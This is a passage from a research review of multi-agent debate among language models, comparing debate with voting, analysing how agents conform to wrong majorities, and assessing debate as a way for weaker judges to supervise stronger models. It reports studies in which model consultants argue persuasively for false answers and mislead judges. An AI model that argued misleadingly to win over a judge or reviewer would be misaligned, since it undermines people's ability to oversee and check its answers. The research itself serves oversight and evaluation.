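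Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, used larger teams and a different control. Ten copies of a small model answered hard maths or exam questions and revised twice before a final vote. In the debates, each agent read the other nine agents' messages, while in the control each revised alone. The control isolates the effect of those messages, but it differs from a plain independent vote because the agents revised their answers first.

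Working alone gave higher accuracy than debate for all three models on both benchmarks, although the two gaps for Llama were small enough to be chance. Qwen2.5-7B scored 61.0% alone and 58.8% in debate on the maths problems, and 66.7% and 60.7% on the exam questions. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. Bertalanič and Fortuna also replaced the peer messages that some agents received with reasoning about unrelated problems. On the maths problems, Qwen scored higher with this irrelevant material (63.2%) than with debate.

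The widest gap is probably exaggerated by a token limit. The model Ministral-3-8B scored 48.3% alone on the maths problems and only 20.7% in debate, but its agents had just 350 tokens per turn. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that this limit cut off most of Ministral's answers in debate on the exam questions, so they raised it to 1,024 for those questions but kept it at 350 for maths.

Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, gave each method the same maximum output, 960 tokens per question, instead of the same number of calls. They compared a single answer, a vote over three answers, and a debate between two agents with a moderator. They tested two models on GSM8K and on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. The vote did best in two of the four combinations of model and dataset, the single answer in one, and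 debate in one.

Debate's win was with Llama on MuSiQue, where it scored 43.7% and the vote scored 40.3%. Over 300 questions, debate got 47 right that the vote got wrong, and 37 wrong that the vote got right, a difference that could easily be chance. Debate also generated several times as much text as the vote, which rarely came near its token limit. On GSM8K, Llama scored 60.7% with debate and 83.3% with the vote. Debaters had at most 192 tokens per turn, which may not be enough to work through a maths problem.

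*Think More or Read More?* (2026) gives a simple argument for why debate should struggle when an agent's reasoning and its peers' messages must fit into one context window. Reading an *m*-token message from each of *n* − 1 peers leaves an agent (*n* − 1)*m* fewer tokens for its own reasoning. If longer reasoning makes answers more accurate, a vote among agents who don't read each other's messages should do at least as well as debate. The exception is when a peer's message lets an agent reach an accuracy that it could not have reached by thinking longer.

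*PACE* (2026) lists further comparisons with similar results. Nguyen and colleagues found that voting matched or beat debate in 93% of the settings that gave both the same window. Tran and Kiela found that a single agent, without voting, matched or beat debate on reasoning benchmarks when both had the same number of thinking tokens.

### Where debate has beaten the vote

Hu, Tan and colleagues tested debate on verdict tasks, such as picking the better of two answers or spotting a false statement. Seven copies of a model judged each case, read each other's judgements and revised their own for up to ten rounds. Of the 22 combinations of model and benchmark, debate beat a vote over seven initial judgements in 15, lost in six and tied in one.

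The results depended heavily on the model. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the strongest model tested, did better with debate on all six benchmarks, by 0.8 to 4.1 points. Qwen's models did worse with debate on four of the six. The largest difference was in favor of voting, on the reasoning benchmark BIG-Bench, where Llama-3.1-8B scored 81.8% with a vote and 74.0% with debate.

Debate could use ten or more times as many calls as the vote in this comparison, but more votes might not have closed the gap. On LLMBar, a test of whether judges can tell which answer follows its instructions, one call to Gemini scored 76.7%, seven votes 77.8% and debate 81.8%. Six extra votes added only about a point, so another 60 seem unlikely to add four. Hu, Tan and colleagues may have found a case where reading another judge's reasons corrects a misreading that more samples would only repeat. Only a test with as many votes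 as debate calls could confirm this.

They also developed a way to end debates early. After each round, they estimate how the number of correct judges varies across the benchmark's questions, and they stop once that distribution has barely changed for two rounds in a row. For Gemini on LLMBar, this rule stopped the debate after five rounds and lowered accuracy by half a point. The method needs questions with known answers, because it counts correct judges. A developer could use it to choose a number of rounds in advance, but not to decide when to stop a debate about a new claim.

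In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) compared self-consistency, self-refinement, debate and mixture-of-agents, in which a model combines the answers of several others, at the same compute budgets. They concluded that multi-agent reasoning makes better use of compute. Part of their analysis covers budgets of 15 to 20 times the compute needed for one step-by-step answer. At that level, a vote may have little left to gain, while an agent that reads other answers can still move away from the answer the model gives most often. However, a result for multi-agent methods as a group is weaker evidence for peer debate in particular. Wunderlich and colleagues also point out that using a larger model can be both better and more efficient than using more compute on a smaller one.

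### Mixing different models

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*, are sceptical of debate among copies of one model and recommend debate among different models instead. This makes sense because different models usually share fewer errors. But that also helps a vote, so a fair test has to compare a debate among different models with a vote among different models.

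Ferreira and colleagues compared debate with voting in 80 teams of three different models. Debate averaged 88.4%, while a vote over nine answers from the same three models averaged 89.4%. The gap was small but consistent, and a second set of questions gave nearly the same result. Mixing different models itself helped some teams a great deal. In 19 cases, a debating team of weak or middling models beat its own best member by at least 10 points. In those cases, debate beat the best member by 13.5 points on average, and the vote beat it by 16.4.

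Debate did best against voting in larger teams. With five agents drawn from four models, it matched a vote over 15 answers, and it beat the vote by 2.8 points on MMLU when the weakest model was the one used twice. That was debate's only significant win among the mixed teams, so it could be due to chance. A team's accuracy depended mainly on how good its members were. Debate accuracy averaged 93.7% for teams of three strong models and 75.6% for teams of three weak ones.

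Giving copies of one model different personas is a simpler way to add variety, but it worked badly for small models. In Ferreira and colleagues' debates, three near-identical personas lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA by 7.3 points compared with no personas, and more varied ones recovered only part of the loss. Personas fitted to the task may do better. When Choi and colleagues used a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician and a programmer for the medical questions, debate scored 84.2% and the vote 82.4%. But with a similar mix of personas on GSM8K, debate scored 80.3% and the vote 93.7%.

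### Ending a debate by vote or by consensus

A debate also needs a rule for turning the discussion into a verdict. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared seven such rules, using three Llama 3 8B agents with expert personas. Under the consensus rules, the agents discussed until more than half, more than two thirds or all of them agreed on an answer. Under the voting rules, they discussed for at least three rounds and then voted on the proposed answers. Both kinds of rule followed a discussion, so neither is a vote over independent answers.

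Consensus beat voting by an average of 2.8 points on three benchmarks of factual knowledge, while voting beat consensus by an average of 13.2 points on three reasoning benchmarks. Voting's lead comes almost entirely from two benchmarks, one of murder mysteries (54.8% against 28.4%) and one of reading (56.7% against 43.6%). On the third, StrategyQA, the two methods differed by 0.2 points. The decision rule may not explain the whole gap, because discussions also ran longer under voting, with an average of 3.4 rounds before a vote succeeded compared with 1.4 before a consensus.

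The reading test includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, and agents were better at recognising these when they decided by consensus, especially when all of them had to agree. A claim that goes beyond its source poses a similar problem. For the drug trial, a strict consensus rule might therefore make agents less likely to wrongly accept a claim, though Kaesberg and colleagues did not test verdicts of that kind.

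They also found that keeping agents apart improved debate. On StrategyQA, accuracy rose by 3.3 points when every agent wrote its own draft before reading any others, and by 7.4 points when agents saw only one another's solutions from the previous round and could not discuss them. Accuracy tended to rise with more agents and fall with more rounds. One would expect this if much of the benefit came from having several separate answers.

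### When debate has a chance

The choice of baseline explains much of the disagreement between studies. Du and colleagues and Kaesberg and colleagues found that debate beat a single answer. Ferreira and colleagues found the same, then compared debate with nine votes. Hu, Tan and colleagues also compared debate with a vote, but the vote used much less compute than the debate.

The remaining positive results suggest that debate is most likely to beat a vote when extra votes have stopped helping. Votes are more likely to stop helping when a question has only two possible verdicts than when it involves arithmetic. If nearly every sample misreads the drug trial in the same way, another vote can't correct the mistake, but a peer's objection could.

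The agents must also be able to recognise a good objection, and small models often seem unable to. When Laddha and colleagues had small models judge whether a solution was correct, debate made them less accurate. Using a stronger model is not enough, though, since Choi and colleagues' GPT-4 agents gained almost nothing from debate. Stronger models may also leave less for other agents to fix. According to *PACE*, Kim and colleagues tested 260 set-ups in which agents used tools, and adding agents began to make results worse once a single agent was right about 45% of the time.

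In nearly all of these experiments, every agent also started with the same material, so a peer could offer a better argument but no new facts. If one agent had read a full trial report and the others only its summary, discussion could bring out facts from the report that more votes based on the summary would not reveal.

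## Why do debating agents agree on wrong answers?

Debating agents usually settle on the answer that most of them gave at the start. If that answer is wrong, the agents that started with the right answer tend to switch during the discussion, and the whole group ends up agreeing on the wrong one. Debate also corrects some errors, so overall accuracy can stay level or even rise while shared errors become more common. Agreement after a debate is therefore weaker evidence of a correct answer than it appears to be.

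### Debating compared with thinking alone

*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral et al., 2026) tested groups of three identical agents on 2,400 questions, divided equally among knowledge and reasoning, values, and safety, such as whether to refuse a harmful request. The agents answered separately, then read one another's responses and answered again, for three rounds. The study repeated this with each of three small open models: Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. In a control called reflection, the agents reconsidered for just as many rounds but saw only their own earlier responses, so comparing the two shows what the peers' messages add.

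To find out when agents decide, Batra and colleagues took the responses in which an agent changed its answer, removed its written reasoning, and made it choose straight after reading the messages. With Qwen, this immediate choice matched the new answer in 65.4% of the changes during debate, compared with 22.3% in reflection. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma. Agents therefore often settle on a new answer before they write any reasons for it, so when a transcript shows an agent arguing its way to a peer's view, the agent may have already decided.

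Agents do respond to their peers' arguments. When Batra and colleagues showed Qwen only the peers' answers, its odds of choosing a peer's answer over its own rose by a factor of about 1.8. When they showed it only the peers' reasoning, the odds rose by a factor of about 3.7. But a bad argument may persuade an agent as quickly as a good one.

### Unanimous and wrong

Debate raised accuracy only slightly over a vote on the first answers, from 88.0% to 89.2% for Qwen, from 77.3% to 77.8% for Llama, and by 1.2 percentage points for Gemma. The gain for Llama could be due to chance. Debate had a larger effect on how often the agents unanimously agreed on a wrong answer, which was 3.1 percentage points higher than in reflection for Qwen, 3.6 points higher for Gemma and 7.4 points higher for Llama.

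After debate, Qwen's majority answer was wrong on 10.8% of the questions, and all three agents agreed on the wrong answer on 9.8%. A team that sent only split verdicts to a human reviewer would therefore catch about one in ten of the errors.

Most of this agreement comes from agents in the minority adopting the initial majority's answer. When the agents started with a two-to-one split, debate made them unanimous 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as reflection did. They settled on the initial majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases. When the initial majority was wrong, debates with Qwen and Llama ended unanimously on that wrong answer 76% of the time. In reflection, this happened 54% of the time with Qwen and 43% with Llama.

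Batra and colleagues also ran twelve rounds on 600 of the questions. Where the agents had disagreed at first, 94% to 99% of debating groups were unanimous by the end, compared with about 36% of reflecting groups. By then, three debating agents gave about as much evidence as one independent voter (1.02 to 1.07 effective votes), while three reflecting agents were worth 1.70 to 2.10 effective votes.

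These results come from models with 8 to 10 billion parameters and from one protocol, in which three copies of a model all read one another's output. Larger models or mixed teams may behave differently. Some of the reference answers may also be wrong, because Claude Opus 5 wrote 110 of the questions that have reference answers, and there are no independent human labels to confirm those answers.

### Three causes of a changed answer

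An agent may change its answer simply because someone repeats the question. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated this effect from peer influence. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult academic multiple-choice questions. On 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, each copy answered again under three conditions, starting from the same first answer each time. It saw nothing from its peers, only their answers, or their answers with reasons.

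That gave 5,200 cases, one for each agent on each question. Hao and colleagues sorted them by the least it took to change the agent's answer:

| What changed the answer | Cases | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being asked again | 1,923 | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Seeing peers' answers | 960 | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Reading peers' reasons | 487 | 146 | 166 | 175 |

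In another 1,687 cases the agent never changed its answer, and 143 fitted none of these categories. More than a third of the answers changed without any peer influence, so comparing answers only before and after a debate will overestimate how much the peers helped or hurt. The share depends heavily on the model. On the same benchmark, it was 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74% for Qwen3-Plus. It also depends on the wording of the prompt. On another benchmark, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when prompted to answer again and 16.7% when prompted to reconsider.

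Peers can correct an agent only if at least one of them has the right answer, and a single right peer is seldom enough. Among wrong agents that stayed wrong when asked again, 49.2% had no peer with the right answer, and only 11.3% faced a majority that was right. Hao and colleagues also ran a test in which they chose the answers of an agent's four peers. The agent was right 5.6% of the time with no right peer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three.

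However, the number of peers supporting an answer only partly explained whether agents switched. After Hao and colleagues adjusted for how many peers supported an agent's first answer, agents that started out wrong and could see a right answer adopted it 33.1% of the time, while agents that started out right adopted a wrong one 24.4% of the time.

Reasons can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. In a further test, a single peer gave a wrong answer, either without an explanation or with a plausible but false one. The explanation raised the share of agents adopting that answer for all three models, from 64.4% to 87.0% for GPT-4o, from 20.0% to 37.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and from 23.4% to 54.4% for Qwen3-Plus. Hao and colleagues chose the cases because they were likely to mislead GPT-4o, so ordinary debates should produce lower rates.

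The group's verdict gained nothing from reading peers' reasons, which cost much more than asking again:

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 75.13% | 700 |
| Vote on five first answers | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Vote after asking again, no peers | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Vote after seeing peers' answers | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| Vote after reading peers' reasons | 77.35% | 7,019 |

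On the questions that had split the group, individual agents were right 45.9% of the time after reading their peers' reasons, compared with 42.2% after just being asked again. But the majority answer was no more accurate overall. Compared with asking again, reading the reasons changed 107 majorities from wrong to right and 107 from right to wrong.

### When a weaker model joins

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested whether a stronger agent improves weaker agents' answers in debate. The models were, from strongest to weakest, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They formed ten groups of three agents, some using one model and others a mix, and compared each group's vote before debate with its vote after two rounds. They used 100 questions from each of three benchmarks and repeated the experiment five times.

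Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 combinations of group and benchmark, including all ten on CommonsenseQA. Many of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, but some are too large for that. On MMLU, a group with one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40.0% to 28.0%. A group with one GPT-4o-mini and two Mistral agents fell from 65.8% to 58.8%, although GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6%. Some mixed groups improved, such as the group with one agent of each kind, which rose from 57.8% to 63.4% on MMLU.

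Even those gains seldom made up for the weaker members. Five of the groups combined GPT-4o-mini with at least one weaker model, and after debate they beat a single GPT-4o-mini in only one of 15 comparisons. The one win was on grade-school maths, where two copies of GPT-4o-mini and one Llama model scored 94.6% and GPT-4o-mini alone scored 93.2%.

Wynn and colleagues found that agents switched from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Hao and colleagues, however, found at least as many corrections as new errors in all eight combinations of model and benchmark they tested. Except in their main experiment, the advantage for corrections could be due to chance.

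### Agents that hardly move

Qian found almost the opposite problem, with agents rarely changing their answers. Groups of two or three agents discussed 50 opinion questions from international surveys, such as whether a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl. Some groups used only GPT-5.6 models, while others also included Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling. Across the groups, an agent's last answer matched its first in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons.

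The agents' tone was much easier to change than their answers to the survey questions. Agents told to seek common ground strongly agreed with 71% to 96% of the messages they replied to, while agents told to test every position hard strongly agreed with only 10% to 19%. The survey answers rarely changed under either instruction, so the tone of a debate is a poor guide to whether it has changed any agent's position.

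Qian's results differ from those of Hao and colleagues partly because the two studies counted different answers. Qian included agents that had agreed from the start and had little reason to switch. Hao and colleagues re-asked agents only about questions that had split the group, and 51% of those answers changed after the agents read their peers' reasons. Those questions were about a fifth of the total. If agents had kept their answers to all the others, about 11% of answers would have changed overall, much closer to the 3% to 8% that Qian observed.

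However, Qian's agents also rarely changed their answers when a peer opposed them. In a separate test, Qian secretly told one agent to argue against its partner's main conclusion. The partner changed its answer in 7.7% of these cases, compared with 6.4% in ordinary debates. The partner had seen its opponent's original answer, which may often have matched its own and made the objection less convincing.

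The questions themselves probably don't explain this stability, even though nobody can prove an opinion wrong. Batra and colleagues also included moral dilemmas and policy questions without a correct answer, and their Qwen agents converged the most on those. Debate raised the share of unanimous groups by 37 points on moral dilemmas and by 34 points on policy questions.

The models and the protocol are other possible explanations. Qian's agents used newer models, and all of them reasoned before each reply. They also answered one message at a time and stated their own position with each reply, while Batra and colleagues' agents read all their peers' responses and then gave a new final answer. Asking for a new answer may suggest that the old one needs updating. Neither study varied the model and the protocol separately on the same questions, so the cause remains unclear.

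Qian's agents sometimes conceded. Agents that strongly agreed with a peer's objection changed their answer every time in the GPT-5.6 groups and 55% of the time in the mixed groups, although each kind of group had only 16 to 20 such cases. In one example, the peer pointed out how people normally read the survey question, which the agent hadn't considered. Qian therefore recommends giving agents different information or tools instead of telling them to disagree.

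### Telling agents to hold firm

Wynn and colleagues told agents to maximise a payoff they would earn for each correct answer. This did not significantly reduce switches from right to wrong answers, and in many cases the switches became more frequent. Bertalanič and Fortuna blame conformity largely on training with human feedback, which they say discourages models from dissenting. If they are right, a line in the prompt may not be enough to undo the effect of that training.

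Hao and colleagues predicted which agents were likely to follow their peers and gave the fifth at highest risk a prompt that encouraged independence. In that group, switches from right to wrong answers fell by 1.4 percentage points, but switches from wrong to right fell by 2.1 points, and accuracy did not measurably change. The same prompt raised accuracy by 14.6 points among high-risk agents that the researchers already knew were right, but a real system can't select those agents without some other way to check their answers.

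### Separate first answers and hidden names

Keeping agents' first answers separate takes little extra work, and most peer debates already do it. Tests by Kaesberg and colleagues showed that it can make debate a little more accurate. Developers can also save the first answers and report them with the verdict, so that a reviewer can see when a unanimous verdict started as a two-to-one split.

Removing names from the messages affects how agents switch answers. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) extended their earlier model of debate, in which an agent adds weight to an answer each time it reads it. Suppose an agent has a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, then reads its own right answer and a peer's wrong one. If each message adds 1, the weights become 4 and 3, and the agent still favours the right answer. If the peer's message counts three times as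 much, the weights become 4 and 5, and the agent now favours the wrong one.

Choi and colleagues estimated this bias by comparing ordinary debates with debates that hid which response was each agent's own. Peers had extra influence in 18 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark. On medical questions, Qwen2.5-32B adopted the peer's answer in 80% of disagreements when the answers were identified as its own or the peer's, and in 51% when they were not. Hiding whose answer was whose reduced its switches from right to wrong by 64% and from wrong to right by only 15%. This better balance of switches is promising, but Hao and colleagues' results show that it does not guarantee a better final vote.

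Batra and colleagues found a bias in the other direction. When they relabelled a peer's response as the agent's own, without changing the wording, the agent's odds of choosing the answer in that response rose by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7. It is unclear why one study found too much trust in peers and the other found more trust in text labelled as the agent's own. Because the label changed the text's influence in both studies, hiding the label could help with either bias.

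### Track records

A system can tell agents how reliable a peer has been instead of hiding the peer's identity. Batra and colleagues described a peer as having either a strong or a poor record on similar questions. Changing the record from poor to strong multiplied the odds that an agent would choose the peer's answer over its own by 1.8 for Qwen, 2.4 for Llama and 6.7 for Gemma. Calling the peer a professor instead of an ordinary member of the public multiplied the odds by only 1.1, 1.0 and 2.2, respectively. All three models were less likely to choose the answer of a professor with a poor record than that of a peer with no description.

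This test used invented records and measured influence, not accuracy. A real record would require past questions with known answers. It would also help little in a debate among copies of one model, which would normally all have the same record.

### Keeping the dissenting messages

*Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tries to stop the majority from overriding other views. After each round, a separate filtering agent picks the responses that differ most from one another and from the majority's answer. Software passes these responses on unchanged, so the agent cannot distort them. Each prompt also includes the majority's answer and a measure of how uncertain each response was.

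Nguyen and colleagues tested four agents on six benchmarks, using models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters:

| Average accuracy | Vote on first answers | Ordinary debate | Debate with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.9% | 52.9% | 55.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.4% | 54.3% | 64.0% |
| Falcon3-7B | 73.3% | 72.2% | 74.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.5% | 68.9% | 71.1% |

The filter improved on ordinary debate by 2 to 10 points. Its lead over the vote is less certain, because Nguyen and colleagues reported the better of two rounds for each debate method, while the vote had only one result. The vote also used fewer calls.

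Dissent may explain only part of the gain from filtering. On arithmetic with Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary debate scored 46.3%. Keeping the answers that differed raised the score to 79.7%, but keeping similar answers still raised it to 73.0%. Much of the improvement on that task may therefore have come from the other changes to the prompt or from giving small models less text.

### Stopping early

Short debates use fewer tokens and are usually almost as accurate as longer ones. In *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026), accuracy was close to its peak from the second round to the fifth, and later rounds mainly used more tokens. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) reports that extra rounds helped little, while increasing the number of agents from two to six raised accuracy on a maths benchmark from 53.4% to 56.6%.

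Extra rounds of debate can also lead agents to agree on a wrong answer. In *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026), agents debated whether documents were relevant to a search. After the second round, further debate pushed them towards wrongly agreeing that the remaining unclear documents were irrelevant. But the best number of rounds varies. In a pilot with 50 difficult science questions, *When Order Matters* (2026) found that accuracy kept rising until the fourth round.

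*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) also describes a rule for deciding during a debate when to stop. After each round, a model scores how closely the agents agree, and a statistical test on the scores determines whether to continue. The paper presents the rule as a way to control cost and states that it doesn't improve the answer by itself.

Stopping a debate early also does little to keep the agents independent. On the questions where Batra and colleagues' agents initially disagreed, three debaters had only 1.15 to 1.33 effective votes after three rounds, while agents reflecting alone still had 1.80 to 2.34.

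## When does hearing both sides help a separate judge?

Hearing both sides helps a judge when one side points out something the judge would have missed and the judge can check it. Experiments have found the largest gains when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. When everyone sees the same material, an opposing debater often keeps a persuasive wrong argument from misleading the judge, but the judge may do just as well deciding alone.

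A judge has an easier task than the agents in a peer debate because it doesn't have to come up with the answer, only check each side's claims and decide which are correct. In the drug example, a critic might object that the fall in deaths is within the margin of error. A judge that wouldn't have looked for that margin on its own can still find it in the summary and confirm the objection.

### Judges who could not read the source

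In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people judged answers to hard reading-comprehension questions without seeing the text. The debaters had the text and could tell the judge about it. With human debaters, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, in which they heard only one side. Dishonest human consultants fooled their judges 40% of the time.

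The advantage disappeared with AI debaters. Judges scored 78% after debate and 80% after consultancy. The models of the time argued badly for wrong answers, so judges could often tell the answers were wrong without an opponent's help.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues ran a similar test in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), with GPT-4-Turbo as the debaters and science-fiction stories as the hidden texts. Two debaters argued for different answers over three rounds. They could quote from the story, and software marked every quotation that matched the text. Debates and consultancies had the same 900-word limit, so a debate did not give the judge more to read.

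| What the judge had | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive by sampling up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. In debates, this helped the side with the right answer more, and the judge became more accurate. In consultancies, it helped the side with the wrong answer more, and the judge became less accurate. An opponent with access to the story can probably expose a misleading quotation, but a judge who hears only a consultant cannot find out what the consultant left out.

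These debates mainly compensated for the judge's lack of access to the text. A model judge was right 92.5% of the time when it could read the whole story, compared with 76% after a debate. If the judge can read the source, giving it the source is therefore better than relying on a debate.

### Judges who see the same material

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested whether debate still helps when nothing is hidden from the judge. They used nine tasks, including maths, logic and science questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters and equal or weaker models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task. But when the judge had the same material as the debaters, debate had little or no advantage over the judge answering the question directly.

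Kenton and colleagues point out that consultancy is a weak baseline. In the standard version, the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%. Debate can therefore outperform consultancy without making the judge more accurate than it would have been alone.

They therefore also let the consultant choose which answer to defend. The judge was as easily convinced when the consultant chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. With an opponent present, the judge was much better at rejecting wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting right ones.

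Whether adding an opponent improves the judge's accuracy depends on how often the proposer is right. Suppose an opponent makes the judge reject another 3% of the right answers and another 20% of the wrong ones. If the proposer is right 70% of the time, the judge loses 2.1 correct verdicts per hundred and gains 6. If the proposer is right 95% of the time, the judge loses 2.85 and gains 1. Debate would then lower accuracy, although it might still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

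### A critic for code and logic puzzles

Elasky and colleagues also let the participants choose their positions, so the critic could agree with the proposer. The proposer and critic ran on the same model, and both they and the weaker judge could see the problem and the answer. The tasks were 976 programming problems, with hidden tests to check the solutions, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another.

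Their measure, macro-F1, averages one score for each of the two verdicts, "right" and "wrong". Each score is

F1 = 2*C* / (2*C* + *E*)

where *C* is the number of times the judge gave that verdict correctly and *E* is its total number of errors. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and the judge approves 65 of those and 20 of the 30 wrong ones. It makes 25 errors, so its F1 is 130/155, or 0.84, for right answers and 20/45, or 0.44, for wrong ones. Its macro-F1 is 0.64.

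If a critic then leads the judge to reject ten more of the wrong answers, macro-F1 rises by 0.17 to 0.81, although only ten more verdicts per hundred are correct. Gains in macro-F1 can therefore look larger than gains in accuracy.

Debate clearly raised macro-F1 for three of the five model pairings. The last two columns of the table come from a review of correct verdicts and show how often the judge had worked through the problem itself.

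| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

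In the three successful pairings, the false acceptance rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while the false rejection rate stayed about the same. The critic gave the judge something specific to check, such as an input that would make the program fail. One-sided explanations had helped judges recognise right answers but also made them more willing to approve wrong ones.

The effect also depends on whether the judge tends to approve or reject answers. Opus 4.5 tended to reject right answers when it saw only the answer. When it could also see the critic's view, its approval rate rose by 33.3 percentage points for right answers and 8.5 points for wrong ones.

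### What the critic needs to be good at

Elasky and colleagues found that, in the pairings that gained, the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the answer. The judge also kept checking the work for itself after reading the critique. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised the critic's opinion.

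The models in all five pairings were better at checking answers than at producing them, but it was not enough for the critic to have this advantage.

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. In every pairing, the two conditions either both held or both failed, so it is unclear whether one alone would be enough. Both puzzle pairings succeeded and used some of the most capable models, so the effect of the critic's advantage is hard to separate from that of general ability or the type of task.

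A further test with the first pairing supports the idea that the critic's advantage matters. Elasky and colleagues replaced the judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the model that was already acting as proposer and critic:

| What the judge saw | Qwen3.5-35B as judge | Qwen3.5-122B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| The answer | 0.661 | 0.801 |
| The answer and the proposer's defence | 0.692 | 0.805 |
| The answer and the critic's view | 0.846 | 0.847 |
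| The full debate | 0.833 | 0.837 |

The stronger judge scored much higher than the weaker one in consultancy, where there is no critic, but no higher in debate, so debate's lead shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. Part of the original lead came from the prompt's instructions to distrust the proposer's defence and build an independent check, which led the weaker judge to overrule correct answers. With a simpler prompt, the weaker judge's consultancy score rose and debate's lead fell from 14.0 points to 7.3.

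Elasky and colleagues also tested whether the gain came from more compute. For the two Qwen pairings, they added a second consultant, which produced and defended its own answer. The judge's score did not clearly change in the larger pairing and fell by 5.6 points in the smaller one, so a second advocate did not help the judge as criticism had.

### One objection is usually enough

Rebuttals added nothing measurable. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the answer and the critic's initial view reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. Dropping the debate speeches cuts the number of model calls from seven to three, one each for the answer, the criticism and the ruling. Rebuttals might still be useful for training debaters, but Elasky and colleagues did not test this.

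In the same pairings, judges who saw the critic's view also scored within three points of the critic. If the critic is trustworthy, a developer could therefore use its verdict without running a separate judge. A separate judge matters more when the critic might gain by misleading people, which is the problem that Irving and colleagues designed debate to solve.

A critic can also expose mistakes in the answer key. In earlier tests on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, judges seemed to approve 90% of wrong answers after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. Elasky and colleagues traced much of this to the benchmark, finding flaws in 646 of its 1,140 tasks, including tests that rejected programs that met the written specification. In one task, the instructions implied a list of ten dates, but the test accepted only nine. Judges who followed the instructions and approved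 a ten-date program were therefore counted as accepting a wrong answer.

### People with beliefs of their own

A human judge often has an opinion before hearing any argument. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They judged factual claims about the disease before and after questioning either one GPT-4o consultant or two GPT-4o debaters. Each format had 448 sessions.

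Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy after consultancy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. The mainstream group and the sceptics both gained about seven points from debate, but consultancy lowered the mainstream group's accuracy by 7.5 points and raised the sceptics' by 5.0. Among sceptics, debate's remaining lead over consultancy could be due to chance.

Consultancy's main danger was misleading people who had started out right. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, the judge kept that answer only 49.3% of the time. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) offers a likely reason. In conversations with people who were unsure of their answers, language models were as persuasive when arguing for false claims as for true ones. Arguing for a false claim worked less well on people who were already confident of the truth. But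 confidence is limited protection, since 45% of answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

Debate also made human judges' confidence a little more informative. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always stating 50% confidence would score 0.25, which is slightly worse than the judges did after debate but better than they did after consultancy.

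### How strong is the evidence from human judges?

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues collected 507 judgements from people and more than 75,000 from models. The questions were about scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as exascale computers and mirror-image molecules. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read three rounds of debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

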